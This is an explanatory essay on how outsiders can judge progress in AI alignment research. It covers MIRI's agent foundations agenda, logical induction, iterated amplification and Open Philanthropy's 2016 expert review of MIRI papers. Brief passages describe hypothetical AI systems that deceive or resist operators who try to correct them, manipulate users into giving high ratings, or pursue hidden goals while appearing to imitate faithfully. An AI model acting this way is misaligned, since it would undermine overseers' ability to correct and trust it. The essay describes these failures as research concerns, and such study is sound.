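# How outsiders can judge progress in AI alignment theory, and what MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy changed

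## The two research programmes and what it means to judge their progress

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) that reliably does what people want, including systems far more capable than any person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, began working on the problem years before most universities and companies did. For much of the 2010s it worked mainly on mathematical definitions and theorems about idealised reasoners, which had little to do with the software of the day. Donors and fellow researchers found it hard to tell whether the work was making progress, and they had less evidence to judge by after November 2018, when MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private.

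Other alignment researchers run experiments on existing kinds of machine-learning systems. Their work produces scores and graphs, which its supporters say make it easier to judge. Sceptics reply that scores only make the work easier to game. The two sides disagree about evaluability, meaning how well an outsider can tell, from the evidence available to them, whether a project is making progress.

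Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that later became one of its main funders, the institute spent several years mostly arguing that AI safety was a problem. It wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. Technical research became its main business in 2013, the year it changed its name. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the new name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had acquired the Summit. It had also handed its rationality training to another organisation, leaving it with only research.

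In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the problem they meant to solve. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with a carelessly chosen goal would have reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist operators who tried to correct it, even if it had no human vices such as a lust for power. Its builders would therefore need to specify goals worth pursuing, make a system that sticks to them, and ensure that it cooperates when they fix their early mistakes.

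Even if a system seems to meet these requirements, Soares and Fallenstein also want a formal understanding of why anyone should trust it. Much of the later disagreement about MIRI's work is about whether such an understanding is attainable and whether it is necessary.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is MIRI's research programme on the basic theory of how agents reason and make decisions when they are part of the world they reason about. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the programme's agenda together with six supporting papers, and MIRI gave the agenda the title "Agent Foundations" in 2016. One part of the agenda, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), seeks complete, principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide. The rest deals with systems that tolerate their programmers' errors and with ways for a system to learn what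 to value.

The case for doing theory first starts from the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that looked relevant. A more intelligent search process would presumably find stranger solutions, so good behaviour in a test environment is weak evidence about behaviour outside it.

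They also want an exact account of the problem the system should solve and of why this particular system will solve it. Explaining why the system will work has to wait until somebody builds it, but the problem can be described exactly before then, and HRAD is an attempt to do that.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which lays out every possible line of play as a branching tree and works backwards from the endings. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the solution defines what a practical chess program is approximating. Without it, a programmer would struggle to justify confidence in any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.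 They concede that application came before theory in many fields, but they claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

One of HRAD's four topics is decision theory, which MIRI thought was unfinished, as the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. In this game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the program treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects. But the copy will do whatever the program does, so both defect and lose out. A better theory would have to specify what would happen if a deterministic program did something it does not in fact do, and no satisfactory account of that existed.

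Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Someone may know exactly how a complicated contraption of chutes and levers works and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out, because tracing its path takes too long. Ordinary probability theory excludes this uncertainty by treating a reasoner as already knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. Research on realistic world-models concerns how an agent should learn about an environment that contains the agent itself. The standard theory places the learner outside the environment, connected to it only by a channel of observations.

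The remaining topic, Vingean reflection (after the novelist Vernor Vinge), is the question of how a system could have good grounds to trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The system cannot check every move the successor would make, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. The natural argument for trust is that the system's own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. In formal logic, this argument leads to inconsistency, for reasons closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

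The way MIRI chose these problems made its results harder for outsiders to judge. Soares and Fallenstein looked for questions that few people were studying and that ordinary AI research might never answer. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because an active community was already working on it. That is a sensible way for a small institute to spend its time, but it also guarantees a shortage of independent experts. Open Philanthropy found few people with the right background to assess MIRI's research, partly because the research often didn't fit within any academic subfield.

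### Prosaic alignment and iterated amplification

Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes people will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods. "Prosaic" refers to the possibility that such AI will arrive without any fundamentally new idea about the nature of intelligence. In that case, researchers can already write down the kind of training procedure involved and ask how to make the outcome safe. Even if a new idea does prove necessary, defenders of prosaic alignment expect much of the work to carry over, since later systems would probably use many of the same techniques.

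Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought the task was probably infeasible because nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Defenders of prosaic alignment replied that impossibility is very hard to establish, since the claim covers every approach anyone might try. They added that if the claim were true, people would badly need to know, and serious attempts were the way to find out. These replies justify making the attempt, but they do not show that it will succeed, and neither side had strong evidence on that point.

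MIRI researchers contributed to both programmes, so the programmes did not divide neatly by organisation. In 2016 MIRI adopted a second agenda alongside agent foundations. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for this agenda, all concerned with increasingly capable learning systems. Hubinger, a MIRI research fellow, also wrote one of the standard catalogues of prosaic proposals, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). It covers only plans that build advanced AI directly through machine learning and explicitly excludes the search for a fundamentally different approach with safer foundations, which is a fair way to draw the boundary between the two programmes.

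The main early example of a prosaic proposal is Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, which addresses a shortage of training signal. A machine-learning system improves by having its output compared with correct examples or given a score. In Go, a program can determine the winner, and for labelling photographs, people can supply the answers. But for a task such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, human judgement may be far from the best available, and the real results take years to come in. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes building a training signal for hard tasks from answers to easier ones.

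Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a human helped by copies of an earlier model, and then repeats the step. One of the toy problems in the 2018 paper shows how a round works. A fixed rule σ moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where the item in position 5 will be after sixteen applications of the rule. The overseer asks the current model where the item will be after eight applications, and the model returns, say, 12. The overseer then asks where an item in position 12 will be after eight more. If the model returns 40, the overseer gives 40 as the final answer, because σ¹⁶(x) = σ⁸(σ⁸(x)). Training then teaches the model to answer the original question with 40 directly.

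Once the model can handle sixteen applications in a single step, the overseer can use it to handle thirty-two. The process can start while the model is still answering at random because the overseer can handle two or three applications without help. In these experiments the overseer was a short hand-written algorithm, but in the proposal it is a person.

To evaluate the transit designs, the person might ask copies of the model to compare costs, estimate how well each design serves different groups of riders, and look for risks. The person would then weigh the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. The definition of a good design is implicit in how the person splits up the question and combines the replies, rather than set by an external score. The hope is that the model learns the person's goals along with the skill.

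Toy problems can't settle whether that hope is justified. Hubinger notes that if training worked perfectly, the result would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so someone has to establish that such a tree would be safe and clever enough. It might fail on tasks that need a flash of insight and are hard to divide into parts. Training might also produce a model that looks like a faithful imitator but is pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) acknowledged that the idea was at a very early stage.

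### Three questions about progress

When someone asks whether a piece of alignment research is progress, they may be asking any of these:

- Is the result correct?
- Does it advance its own agenda?
- Would success on that agenda make AI safer?

Each question calls for different evidence. A reader can settle whether a result is correct by checking a proof or repeating an experiment. Judging whether it advances its agenda requires someone who knows what the agenda still lacks and can tell a central obstacle from a side problem. Answering the question about safety is partly forecasting, because it depends on what kind of AI people build and which failures turn out to matter. A person can be excellent at the mathematics without having special insight into either.

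A 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar shows how widely the answers can differ. It deals with reflective reasoning, which means getting a computer system to reason reliably about computations like its own. It works in higher-order logic, a formal language used by proof-checking software, and appeared in the proceedings of a conference on interactive theorem proving. Open Philanthropy had unusual difficulty finding a suitable outside reviewer, but the one it found called the work technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. So an outsider with the right training could assess the result as logic.

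That training was little help with the question about safety. The paper would lead to safer AI only if further work extended its result into a general theory of how a system can trust reasoners like itself, designers of advanced AI could apply that theory, and they would make dangerous mistakes without it. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They could hold either view and still accept the whole proof.

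Experimental work has the same gap, though it is less obvious there. Anyone can check whether the model's answers to the permutation problem are correct by comparing them with those of a short program. The experiments also advance the agenda somewhat, because they show that a model can learn from a decomposition without an answer key. But Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, which is the assumption the proposal most depends on. The experiments also leave open how much safer the world would be if people could.

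In the permutation problem, people can check a method or a judge against ground truth, the known right answer, which the short program supplies. There is no ground truth for a research agenda's effect on safety until advanced systems exist, and by then it may be too late to change course. Funders and readers therefore rely instead on proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what they care about, such as the number of papers a group publishes, referees' opinions or test scores.

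Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimise for it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The system might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. A research group whose funding depends on publications or test scores faces a milder version of the same pressure.

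## What a published theorem lets an outsider check

A proof offers some protection against this pressure, because a reader can check it line by line whatever its author stood to gain. Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016, is therefore a favourable test case for judging agent foundations from outside. Its exact definitions, algorithm and full proofs are all public. If outsiders cannot tell what this result is worth, they will struggle even more with unfinished ideas.

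### Probabilities for unproved claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses logical uncertainty, such as the doubt a reasoner has about the 87,653rd digit of π when it hasn't had time to calculate it.

Ordinary probability theory rules out this doubt because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose φ is true. In logic a true statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as confident of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

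It was also unclear what would count as a solution. Researchers had mostly listed properties that good reasoning about mathematics ought to have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen of them. For example, a program should be able to compute the probabilities a reasoner assigns to mathematical claims, and those probabilities should become logically consistent as its thinking time grows without limit. The reasoner should also not be certain of claims it has no proof for. No method can have all seventeen properties, because some are incompatible.

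### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 75%, anyone may buy or sell its share for 75 cents. A slow theorem-prover outputs a growing list of proved sentences.

The traders in this market are computer programs that read the price history each day and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Such a trader can look for patterns, but it cannot finish every long calculation.

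Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. From then on, the trader pays 50 cents a day for a share worth $1, so its profit grows without limit.

For each day n, the general definition considers every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved by that day, and values the trader's cash and shares under each. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which amounts to unlimited profit from a limited stake. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain the idea in one paragraph of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*,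 so even readers who never follow the proof can learn what it proves.

The definition also covers sentences that a theory can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove φ or ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment of truth values.

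A long-standing argument for ordinary probability theory has a similar form. It holds that a rational person's beliefs should never let a bookmaker construct bets that are sure to take the person's money. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the person has not worked out can construct such bets, so by this standard a rational person must know every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time.

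### How the algorithm meets it

Setting the prices looks circular because the day's prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above, there is no price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

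One of the algorithm's three parts, the market maker, searches for prices at which a given trader cannot profit. It adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices does not change under this rule. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, since any other trade would change the price, and neither kind of trade can make money. In practice the market maker finds a close approximation to these prices, which limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. These limits are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the total gain never exceeds $1.

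A budgeting routine scales down any trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a set number of dollars, b.

Finally, a trading firm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. A program can list them, and the firm gives the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2. It also makes a fixed fraction of each trader's trades, so if any of them could make unlimited profit, the firm would too.

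Each day the algorithm uses the market maker to set prices against the firm. The firm never makes more than $1, so no trader on the list makes an unlimited profit, and the algorithm meets the criterion. This is the main argument, and it uses no assumption about AI. The paper fills in the details.

### Two properties that follow

Garrabrant and colleagues call the first property provability induction. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however hard the theorems are to prove. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is short, but proving it may mean running the program for an enormous time. The reasoner eventually learns to be nearly sure of each such sentence by day n, long before the proof arrives.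 If it kept pricing them at 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect 10 cents of profit and start again.

The other property concerns sequences with no pattern that the reasoner can find in time. For example, the reasoner might have to price claims that certain very remote digits of π are 7s, where the positions grow so fast that nobody can compute each digit by the day its claim must be priced. Suppose a share in each claim pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and the reasoner prices it at 6 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until someone computes the digit, and then buys another. If a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, 1,000 shares cost $60 and pay about $100. The trader's profit can grow without limit, while its stake stays small because it holds only one unsettled share at a time. At 15 cents, the trader would sell instead and gain about 5 cents a share. The reasoner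 can prevent such unlimited profits only by keeping each price near 10 cents until it has the resources to learn the digit.

In this example, Garrabrant and colleagues assume without proof that no strategy of the permitted kind can pick out the 7s in π more often than one time in ten. They prove that if the digits behave this way, the probabilities approach 10%.

### What remains open after the proof

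A reader with the right training can check all of this and point to the line where they find a gap, which few kinds of research let an outsider do.

It is much harder to say how good the reasoner is at any particular time. The properties describe what happens as n grows without limit, and a reasoner could quote absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, because a finite run of mistakes gives a trader only a finite profit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can take an arbitrary theorem and compute a day after which its price will stay above, say, 99 cents. A program that could do this for every theorem and every level of confidence could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this.

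MIRI never claimed that its algorithms were practical. When a reviewer complained about the running time of an earlier one, Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the institute was not looking for practical algorithms. He argued that even a hopelessly slow program was progress, because the standard theories of ideal learning were uncomputable. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise call their algorithm impractical, because it cannot decide which questions deserve its attention and uses its resources inefficiently. They hope it will eventually influence practice as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction did. That theory is uncomputable, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. The same may happen with their algorithm, but the proof does not make it likely.

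Readers can also question whether the criterion is the right definition of good reasoning. The best evidence that it is comes from how Garrabrant and colleagues reached their results. They designed the algorithm to have two of the seventeen properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that ten more followed. Several of those ten had been in the literature for decades, so it is less likely that they chose the targets to suit the result. I think this is fairly strong evidence that the criterion is natural. But Garrabrant and colleagues concede that people could disagree about how well the algorithm achieves some of the properties, since it may achieve them only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

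The connection to safety is even weaker. One result relates to a problem on MIRI's agenda, how a system could trust a more capable successor. Given that it will later assign a claim a probability above 95%, a logical inductor already assigns that claim a probability of roughly 95% or more, and it avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This is a form of trust in its own future beliefs about mathematics, and it does not show what a successor would want or do. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that reliable systems will be easier to build if engineers can relate practical shortcuts to an ideal method that behaves well, but they present this only as a belief.

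Soares traced most of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two questions that the logical induction proof does not answer: how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how much basic research can change what kind of AI arrives first.

### Deconfusion as a standard of success

MIRI had a standard that did not depend on practical use. In a 2018 update that Soares endorsed and partly wrote, MIRI described its aim as deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is infinity. At ten, he was as muddled about it as the best mathematicians of 1700. He was puzzled about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts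 that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700. Deconfusion can therefore pass from one person to another, including to people much less able than whoever achieved it.

By this standard, the theorems in the logical induction paper are mainly a sign of another change. Soares wrote that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible-looking probabilities to mathematical facts, and now people could. An outsider can partly check this claim against the paper's own account of earlier work. A computable procedure that Demski published in 2012 already gave probabilities that were consistent in the limit. Logical induction added the ability to reach reasonable probabilities well before proofs are found. The advance is real, but whether it was a step from no theory to some theory depends on what counts as sensible.

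Soares acknowledged that such progress is hard to see. He wrote that, for the moment, people would have to recognise it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would consider its new work of no practical interest. He also noted that a clarifying statement is an unimpressive result because it usually sounds obvious once somebody has made it. He apologised that his own academic papers explained poorly what he had been confused about.

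That last admission matters because deconfusion is a change from one state of understanding to another. If a paper leaves out the earlier state, readers have nothing to compare the later one with, and a real clarification can look like a platitude to someone who never had the confusion.

One way a concept would clearly fail this standard is by leading careful users into contradiction. Mathematics is a good way to expose contradictions, but consistency is a weak requirement, because a consistent definition may have nothing to do with the AI that people eventually build.

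Another possible failure is that the understanding does not spread. Soares argued that deconfusion can pass between people, so it would be a bad sign if competent readers studied the papers and came away no clearer. He reported something close to this, having repeatedly met deep misunderstandings among people who had read MIRI's papers and tried to work out the motivation behind them. He took this to mean that the ideas were at an early stage and needed more distillation, which could well be true. But readers would also be confused by a programme that was making no progress, so outsiders cannot tell from this evidence, at this stage, which explanation is right.

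Lack of use by working engineers does not count as failure either, since Soares wrote that these theories were not meant to be practically relevant to them. But he mentioned that MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. A public list of those feats, drawn up in advance, would let outsiders check which ones MIRI had achieved.

In MIRI's own historical example, Soares wrote that conversations about AI risk in the late 1990s went in circles, with people objecting that intelligence was an incoherent concept or that someone could just unplug the machine. Twenty years later, he wrote, a 14-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Soares argued that machine-learning scientists began to take the subject seriously only after its main proponents had become less confused, because good scientists can tell when concepts are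 incoherent. This history is some evidence for his argument, but ideas can also spread without being clear, and AI systems became far more capable over those years, which could explain much of the change in attitude.

The standard is easiest to check when researchers name a problem before anyone has solved it. Logical induction does fairly well by this test. Soares explained that one earlier MIRI paper had a method for respecting logical relationships between claims, such as two claims that cannot both be true, while another had a method for learning statistical patterns, such as the frequency of digits. The simple ways of doing each appeared incompatible, but logical induction does both, which a mathematician can confirm by reading the three papers. Soares hoped that as MIRI built a record of solving such problems, or failing to, it would become easier to judge its mathematical intuitions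 objectively. Such a record could show that MIRI was advancing its own agenda, but it would be much weaker evidence that these were the problems that needed solving.

### Faraday, Maxwell and the missing failures

Soares used examples from the history of science to argue that vague intuitions can be worth years of work. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later read the work and invented a mathematical language to express it in a few equations. Archimedes could solve calculus problems long before calculus was something a student could learn. MIRI's other examples include Cauchy's rebuilding of mathematical analysis and the slow acceptance of complex numbers.

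The obvious objection to these examples is that they are all successes. We know that Faraday's intuitions were worth formalising because Maxwell formalised them. People whose equally strong intuitions led nowhere are much less likely to be remembered, so a list like this cannot show how often the approach works. Some of the people who failed were serious scientists. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, and capable mathematicians developed the theory for years before physicists abandoned it. The examples do show that researchers can be on the right track before they can explain themselves, but they are almost no help to a donor judging how likely that is for a particular group.

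The comparison with Faraday also fails where it matters most to an outsider, because outsiders could see that his work was productive before the theory was clarified. Anyone who distrusted his picture of lines of force could still move a magnet through a coil and see the needle of a meter jump. Calculus, too, gave correct answers long before Cauchy put it on firmer foundations. MIRI was trying to clarify the behaviour of systems that did not yet exist, so it had no equivalent experiment to show outsiders.

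### Why conceptual work is harder to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general account of this difficulty in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He asks whether people could trust AI systems to do alignment research, which depends heavily on whether anyone can tell good research from bad. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate is work judged mainly by whether some number improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. Next comes what he calls normal science, where researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data. These questions are fuzzier, but experts in physics and biology have agreed on answers to a great many of them.

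Carlsmith attributes this success to experiments, which keep correcting the ideas, and to formal methods, which let people check mathematics even without a computer. Progress seems harder in fields where either is scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to the working brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and physicists find it hard to settle disputes about theories that make no testable predictions.

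Research is conceptual when neither method can provide most of the answer and people have to rely on thinking about the question. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he considers humanity's record of agreement and clear progress much weaker. He thinks some alignment research is conceptual too, though a lot of it looks like normal science.

He counts mathematics as normal science, so the logical induction paper contains both normal science and conceptual work. An outsider can check the proof that the algorithm meets the criterion. The claims that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, and that capturing it will help people build safer AI, are conceptual. Experimental work is also mixed, because the claim that a test result matters for future systems is partly conceptual.

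Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for a check. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement should set the standard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. Systematic errors are also a problem for human researchers, because adding reviewers with the same blind spot does not remove it.

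When people cannot evaluate a piece of work directly, they can look at the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who cannot follow the physics in a string theory textbook can still ask about the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it. Outsiders can do the same with MIRI. Its theorems are good evidence that its researchers were capable mathematicians, but weaker evidence that they were right about which confusions were obstacles to safe AI, because nobody had yet been able to check that judgement.

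## What expert reviewers concluded in 2016 and 2017

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked twelve experts to judge some of the institute's recent work. Soares wrote down what he expected them to say before they started, and Open Philanthropy later published many of the reviews. Readers can therefore treat the exercise as a small study with a design, a sample and a set of predictions.

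### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflective reasoning
- *Inductive Coherence*, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relationships between them
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a method for learning statistical patterns when the answers arrive late
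- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

All five belonged to HRAD, and all but the reflection paper dealt with logical uncertainty.

Each of the four papers went to two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors (drawn from Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and to one or two outside reviewers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

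Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two groups different questions. He asked the outsiders whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning under limited computing time. He asked the advisors how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda itself, and how useful further work of this kind would be in addressing AI risk. It was sensible to leave AI risk to the advisors, since a professor of logic has no special ability to forecast how AI will develop.

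Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it related to safety. Finally, he met for a day with Beckstead, the advisors and the executive director, Holden Karnofsky, to discuss their impressions.

The choice of papers limits what anyone can conclude from the results. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, and to avoid older work that Christiano might have collaborated on. Both requests make sense for a funder considering whether to pay for new hires, but they produce a poor sample of the best work MIRI could do. Logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work, did not go to outside reviewers because it was still unwritten and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.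 Dewey and Christiano reviewed it based on a presentation.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, three for each paper. The most favourable review came from the outside reviewer of the reflection paper, who estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. This reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted two omissions. Fallenstein and Kumar motivated the work with programs that update themselves but had not tried their method on one. They also did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside the logic, which such programs would need. The reviewer remarked that a non-expert could easily miss the second omission.

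The two advisors who reviewed the same paper were more interested in whether the problem was real. The first expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, so obstacles to proving theorems would not matter much. The second thought the paper was a meaningful step forward if the obstacle was real, but doubted that it was. This advisor expected developers to train systems to reason well and then test whether they did. Even so, the second rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety proposals, while the first rated it less promising than usual.

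*Inductive Coherence* received less favorable reviews. One outside reviewer thought its theorems were probably correct but couldn't see why the properties it guaranteed were the right ones. The method's estimates approach a final value as computing time grows, but the reviewer suspected that nobody could calculate how close a given estimate was, so someone who had to make a decision now would not know how far to trust it. An advisor raised a related worry about safety. A reasoner could satisfy the definition and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. Another reasoner might miss many patterns and still be safe because it was suitably unsure.

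The same advisor gave an example of research that looked more useful. Q-learning, a popular method for teaching a program the value of the situations it may face, tends to overestimate those values. Researchers had recently corrected this with a variant called double Q-learning, which also improved performance in modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing but thought machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

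Reviewers were hardest on the paper about delayed answers. It concerns a program that must predict the results of calculations, some of which take so long that the delays grow without limit. MIRI's algorithm eventually predicts as well as the best forecaster on a list, provided the list includes one whose predictions can't be improved with the same information. Neither outside reviewer thought the work added much, but they disagreed about how hard and how new it was. One thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a rigorous proof in another month or two, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. One reviewer cited a 2013 theorem that already allowed for unbounded delays, while the other believed nobody else had considered them.

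The reviewers were more useful on whether the proof was correct. One pointed to specific problems, including a step that treated a random quantity as fixed, and concluded that the result was not established, though probably fixable with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications and updated the paper. The reviewer found these gaps despite thinking the paper explained its motivation poorly.

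The same reviewer found a gap in a proof but overlooked the reason for writing the paper, asking why MIRI hadn't used a simpler standard method that weights each forecaster by its past record. Soares replied that the paper includes an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a fair coin toss settles a whole batch of outcomes, each batch is longer than the last, and forecasters learn no outcomes until the batch ends. After a long batch of heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads has an excellent record. The weighted method therefore becomes nearly certain of heads for the next batch, even though that batch depends on a new toss.

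Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work overall technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The reflection paper was an exception, and *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews. After discussion with its advisors, Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed work together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

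The comparison covers only a handful of results, chosen partly to represent newer staff. It sounds damning because MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it is weak evidence of what the whole institute produced for that money. It is also unclear what the imaginary student has to do. One of MIRI's defenders said he would be ecstatic if a bright student, told to work on AI safety and then left alone, came back with results like these. He cared about MIRI's theory-building, whereas he took the comparison to be about how hard its theorems were to prove. One reviewer answered that they had considered the theory too. The published reviews support this reply, since the objections to *Inductive Coherence* were mostly about whether its central definition was a good one.

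### What Soares had predicted

Before seeing the reviews, Beckstead wanted to decide how much weight they deserved, so he asked Soares for forecasts. For each paper, Soares estimated the probabilities of a "bad", "meh" or "good" response from outside reviewers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What reviewers said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone that few people could have attempted |
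| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting advisors and outsiders together |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Apparently correct, but neither outsider was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proof, and little added to what was known |

Soares was right about the general tone and some of the reasons. He expected reviewers to complain that the paper on delays ignored obvious simplifications, and they did. He was wrong about the reflection paper, which did better than he expected. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. Four papers are too few to measure anyone's forecasting skill, but he clearly predicted criticism in advance rather than making excuses for it afterward.

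Before the review began, Soares expected more approval from advisors who judged the work by MIRI's own aims. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance of a "good" rating for progress on the agenda, but only 20% for its importance to AI risk. For the reflection paper, the figures were 50% and 15%. He therefore expected most of the advisors' doubts to be about whether the agenda mattered.

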